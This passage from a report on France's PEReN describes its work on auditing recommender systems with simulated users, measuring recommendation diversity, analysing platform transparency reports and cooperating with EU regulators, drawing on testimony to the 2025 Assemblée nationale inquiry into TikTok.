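The same approach could test a feed that supposedly works without profiling. Two profiles with very different histories but the same language and location should receive similar recommendations once both have switched to that feed. Solarova and colleagues note that conventional auditors can confirm that such an option exists but cannot tell whether it stops profiling.

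They recommend adding simulated users to the annual audits. They work on this method themselves, and they cite evidence that small choices, such as the length of a session, can change the result. An Article 37 auditor can deal with this better than an outsider, because the platform has to cooperate. The auditor could ask for usage statistics to make the profiles realistic, and for a record of every change to the algorithm during the test.

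## What the studies found and how regulators used them

### Filter bubbles on TikTok

PEReN had tried simulated users itself in 2022, in one of the first five experiments it ran under its special data-collection power. It launched the project on its own initiative to find out whether a program could detect filter bubbles on a video-sharing network without storing or analysing the videos.

A program simulated a user with fixed preferences on the mobile app. Language software identified the topic of each recommended video from keywords in its description. PEReN then checked whether the topics the simulated user had watched became more common in later recommendations. A large increase would suggest a filter bubble. PEReN did not consider filter bubbles harmful in themselves, but thought they could reinforce some users' existing beliefs on sensitive subjects.

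The collection tool worked, but the topic analysis did not, because it relied on video descriptions. On several social networks, these help people find a video but don't summarise it. A creator might post a dieting video with the day's most popular hashtags and without mentioning dieting. If dieting videos rose from 10% to 50% of a feed, but only half of their descriptions mentioned dieting, the program would record a rise from 5% to 25%, half the real change. It could also overestimate a change if many unrelated videos carried the same popular hashtag. PEReN concluded that it needed to analyse the videos' images and soundtracks.

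PEReN continued the project in 2023 as public research, using the videos themselves. It described the new version as a more precise way to measure the effect, but its activity report for that year contains no measurements.

In May 2025, Deffieux told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale (2025) into TikTok's psychological effects on minors that TikTok was the platform PEReN had tested. PEReN had set up phones to simulate interest in one topic and then another, and had measured how quickly the algorithm detected the first interest and the switch. Deffieux described the algorithm as very powerful and fast, but he gave no figures and did not specify whether the result came from the 2022 prototype or the later version.

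The speed with which TikTok's algorithm detects a user's interests does not by itself prove that it creates filter bubbles. An algorithm that quickly detects an interest can soon fill a feed with one subject, but if it detects a change of interest just as quickly, the user can easily change what the feed shows. To show a filter bubble, PEReN would have to measure how much less diverse the feed became and for how long.

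It is hard to measure how quickly TikTok's algorithm responds to a user. Deffieux explained that TikTok's servers send videos to the phone in batches of eight, and the phone stores them until the user watches them. The servers have therefore chosen the next few videos before the user reacts to the current one. A tester who ignores this delay will underestimate how quickly the algorithm responds.

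ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has published a description of a recommender system called Monolith, which trains continuously and favours recent content. This could explain a quick response to new interests. But PEReN had not analysed Monolith, and Deffieux did not know whether the TikTok app uses it.

### Test profiles in use

After the 2022 experiment, PEReN continued to develop test profiles in 2023 for its shared collection tool, even though each platform needs its own code.

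Video-on-demand services have to give prominence to French and European works, but different subscribers may see different recommendations. In 2023 PEReN developed a tool for Arcom that automatically records what the services recommend and takes personalisation into account. Checking the prominence of these works is easier than detecting a filter bubble, since a film's nationality is usually on record and the program does not have to infer it from a description. PEReN did not report whether any service had broken the rule.

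A test of what TikTok shows teenagers would be harder. Deffieux said PEReN had received requests for such a test. PEReN would have to open accounts under false identities, interact with the platform and probably post content so that the algorithm treated the accounts as real. It has the technical and statistical skills to do this but not the legal authority. Investigators at the DGCCRF, the French consumer protection authority, are allowed to use assumed identities, so a joint project might be possible.

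Google voluntarily let PEReN change the parameters of its recommender system and observe the effects on the user's side. This gave PEReN at least one opportunity to compare a system's actual settings with what an outsider can see. Deffieux told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the access had helped PEReN develop tools for understanding such algorithms. He did not say how accurately the tools could infer the settings from the recommendations alone, which would be the most useful result for an auditor.

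### Recommendation without profiling

In 2022 the Ministry of Culture asked PEReN what would happen when very large platforms had to offer recommendations without profiling, as Article 38 of the DSA requires. The ministry wanted to know whether the recommendations would be less relevant and whether users' exposure to harmful content would rise or fall. It was particularly interested in the press, because the change could affect how visible publishers' articles are, and their advertising income partly depends on this visibility.

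PEReN's first year of work produced a plan for answering the ministry's question. PEReN began by reviewing existing research on how recommender systems work, which academic datasets were available and what was different about recommending news. It also studied how far various platforms depended on personal data, and proposed ways to test the effects on real data from a social network or a news aggregator.

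The effect of removing profiling depends on what replaces it. A platform could rank articles by date, which favours publishers that post often, or by overall popularity, which favours outlets that are already large. Without profiling, a platform cannot keep showing self-harm videos to a teenager because she watched similar ones before. But a popularity ranking could recommend a shocking video to many people who have never shown interest in the subject.

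The effect also depends on how many people choose the feed without profiling, since Article 38 lets platforms keep profiling in their other feeds. Suppose news makes up 10% of what people see in the usual feed and 15% in the one without profiling. If 4% of users switch, and they use the platform as much as everyone else, news rises only to 10.2% of what users see overall.

In 2023, PEReN moved on to a real platform, studying how personalisation affected the visibility and diversity of French media on an online video service. It did not name the service or give the results, and it did not mention harmful content when describing this stage. Deffieux later said that PEReN had run experiments on personalisation on YouTube, which may be the same work. He called YouTube fairly cooperative.

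PEReN also studied how to measure diversity, which matters for both the press study and the work on filter bubbles. A platform can recommend a wide range of content overall while showing each user only one subject, so an auditor must decide whether to measure diversity for all users together or for each one. PEReN developed a measure that compares recommendations with the user's history and accounts for how closely topics are related. It arranged content in a tree of categories and tested the measure on a dataset.

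In a simple version of the tree, football and rugby are one step apart because both are sports, while football and opera are two steps apart. A feed with five football videos and five rugby videos has an average distance of 0.56 between pairs of videos. Replacing the rugby videos with opera videos doubles the average to 1.11. A measure that only counts topics would give both feeds the same score.

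The user's history matters because a narrow feed may reflect narrow tastes. A feed that is 60% football is more varied than a history that is 90% football. For someone whose history is 30% football, the same feed is a sign that the algorithm has narrowed the selection.

### Moderation and transparency reports

In 2022 PEReN helped Arcom design the transparency reports that platforms had to produce on content moderation. It also studied moderation algorithms and helped decide how to track the published indicators. For its own research, it built a tool that converts transparency reports into a format that people and programs can analyse more easily.

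At the end of 2023, PEReN opened a public website on platform governance. It lists the policies, transparency reports and data available for every very large platform and search engine, and charts some of the figures. PEReN also published a program that extracts tables from PDF files and displays the original beside the result, so users can check for errors.

These tools make the reports easier to compare but cannot correct the platforms' figures. Cécile Augeraud, a police official, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that in 2024 the police had asked TikTok to remove about 750 items under one French law. Arthur Delaporte, who chaired the inquiry, pointed out that TikTok's own reports listed only about 170 requests for the first half of the year and 250 for the second. Augeraud could not explain the difference, and said the police counted mostly by hand. One possible reason is that a single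 request can cover several items.

PEReN found similar problems in the working-time and pay figures that ride-hailing and delivery companies have to publish. It analysed these figures for ARPE, the French authority for labour relations on work platforms. Some problems came from the companies' self-reporting and others from indicators that companies could interpret differently. ARPE published charts from this work.

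Arcom could check platforms better if it had its own records. PEReN worked with it on a reporting system for trusted flaggers, which are organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first under the DSA. The system records the date of each report to give Arcom data on how long platforms take to respond. Arcom must also give the French parliament a yearly analysis of moderation reports from online intermediaries established in France. PEReN's work on indicators could help with this, but the analysis leaves out platforms established elsewhere, such as TikTok, whose EU base is in Ireland.

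In 2023, PEReN started developing a tool to detect hate speech in French so that it could assess moderation directly. It worked with researchers and tested open-source language models, partly because there was little labelled French data. In April 2024, it asked TikTok for access to its API for researchers.

TikTok first asked for proof that PEReN would not share its access with other parts of the government. This was a reasonable request, since PEReN answers to three ministers. But TikTok later asked PEReN to meet the DSA's conditions for vetted researchers, which Deffieux said did not apply to this type of request. After a year, PEReN still had no access. It planned to apply again once the new French decree was in force.

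Deffieux therefore lacked the data to answer when Laure Miller, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether harmful content stayed on TikTok because the company was unwilling to remove it. He said that when a platform bans a hashtag or emoji used as a code for such content, users find another within a minute. But he added that automatic moderation by keyword would have been easy in many cases.

### Viral posts on Twitter

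PEReN began studying viral posts on French-language Twitter in 2021, when the Ministry of Culture and Arcom asked whether the way posts spread could help estimate how common potentially harmful ones were.

In 2022 PEReN concentrated on highly visible posts. It had planned to test whether posts that fact-checkers rated false spread differently from those they rated true. Its report for 2022 gives no result for this test, and the project is not in the list for 2023.

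Even a real difference might not be enough to identify false posts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 viral posts are false, and a program flags 80% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones. It would flag 40 false posts and 95 true ones, so most of the posts it flagged would be true. Such a program could help fact-checkers choose what to read first, but a platform should not use it to remove posts.

It is also hard to tell why a post spreads. Deffieux noted that influencers may discuss a topic because it is already popular, or that it may become popular because they discuss it. The algorithm may also be responsible. The speed of the spread does not show which explanation is right.

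PEReN built a dashboard for VIGINUM, the French state service that monitors foreign digital interference, to follow groups of hashtags on Twitter. Analysts who already suspect an interference campaign can use such a tool even if they have no general method for identifying false posts.

### PEReN's part in EU regulation

During the negotiations on the DSA and the DMA, PEReN advised the economy ministry's team on the scope of duties such as risk assessment, on the rules against platforms favouring their own products, and on ways to measure compliance. It also analysed for the ministry when a web browser should count as a core platform service under the DMA. The final DMA includes browsers, but PEReN did not claim that its analysis was the reason, and its activity reports do not identify any provision of either law that changed because of its advice.

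PEReN had a similar advisory role outside the EU. It represented France in drawing up a plan to evaluate algorithms under the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online.

After building its age-check prototype, PEReN helped the French regulator Arcom draft minimum technical requirements for the age verification that pornographic sites use to keep out minors. Arcom opened a public consultation on the draft in April 2024 and later published the final requirements.

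In 2023 PEReN signed an agreement with the European Commission to exchange methods and expertise, and the two renewed it in 2024. The Commission can ask PEReN for help in applying the DSA and the DMA, under confidentiality rules. PEReN and the Commission also organised a competition in Brussels in February 2024 to create open-source tools for studying platform algorithms.

Deffieux told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that PEReN had worked for the Commission on DSA investigations, especially on methods of proof robust enough to use in litigation. He did not name the investigations or say whether the Commission had relied on PEReN's methods in a decision.

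The Commission also has its own technical service, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), in Seville. PEReN presented its filter-bubble work at the centre's launch in April 2023, at the Commission's invitation. In his foreword to the 2022 activity report, Deffieux wrote that the Commission had chosen a model similar to PEReN's for ECAT, but he cited no Commission document showing that it had followed PEReN's example. Both services provide technical support for enforcing digital rules, though ECAT serves the Commission while PEReN divides its time among many authorities.

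### Practical uses and outside views

PEReN's activity reports for 2022 and 2023 describe several other projects with a specific user:

| Body | PEReN's work | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Centre national de la musique, the French public body for music | Indicators for tracking fake streams, which inflate an artist's number of plays | The Centre recommended them in its January 2023 report |
| ARPE | A tool that finds ride-hailing and delivery platforms from public app data | ARPE used it to prepare electoral lists for the 2024 elections of workers' representatives |
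| Directorate General for Enterprise | A study of the sellers that marketplaces feature in France, Germany and Italy | The directorate produced an overview to inform policy recommendations |
| DGCCRF | A tool that collects influencers' short-lived posts | Investigators were testing it in mid-2024 |

None of these practical uses is a sanction. Neither PEReN's three activity reports nor the published record of the 2025 hearing mentions a fine or ruling that relied on PEReN's evidence. Confidentiality may partly explain this, since the hearing was closed and Deffieux had the right to remove passages from the record.

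Four of PEReN's partners, the competition authority, the CNIL, the transport regulator and VIGINUM, praised it in its 2021 activity report, but PEReN chose which comments to print. Deffieux cited the annual study of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, as recognition of PEReN's success. At another hearing of the Assemblée nationale inquiry, a speaker presented PEReN as one of two French initiatives for reducing regulators' lack of information. That supports the reason for creating PEReN, but it is not an assessment of its results.

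Parliament has also asked PEReN for help in understanding TikTok. Before the 2025 inquiry, PEReN answered questions for the inquiry that led to the Sénat's *L’utilisation du réseau social TikTok, son exploitation des données, sa stratégie d’influence* (2023). Deffieux said PEReN had explained the difference between studying the app on a phone and studying the servers that choose the videos. The app contains some machine learning, but the servers matter more. PEReN had never been able to visit TikTok's transparency centres.

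Members of the 2025 inquiry were frustrated by how little PEReN had published. When Miller asked whether PEReN's work was public, Deffieux said it favoured publication but this rarely happened. PEReN agrees at the start of each project how confidential it will be with the body that requests it. Confidentiality is understandable during an investigation, but less so for a general study such as the one on press visibility, which other researchers could have checked and repeated. Later in the hearing, Delaporte said the inquiry's members had only just learned of some studies, and he asked for copies, including unfinished work that could help them understand the algorithm.

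The inquiry published its conclusions in September 2025 in the Assemblée nationale's *Les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the inquiry called for stricter application of the DSA, more transparent algorithms and a new EU duty of "algorithmic pluralism", based on the principle of media pluralism. A regulator enforcing this duty would need an agreed way to measure the diversity of recommendations, so PEReN's work on diversity could become more useful if the EU adopts the proposal.
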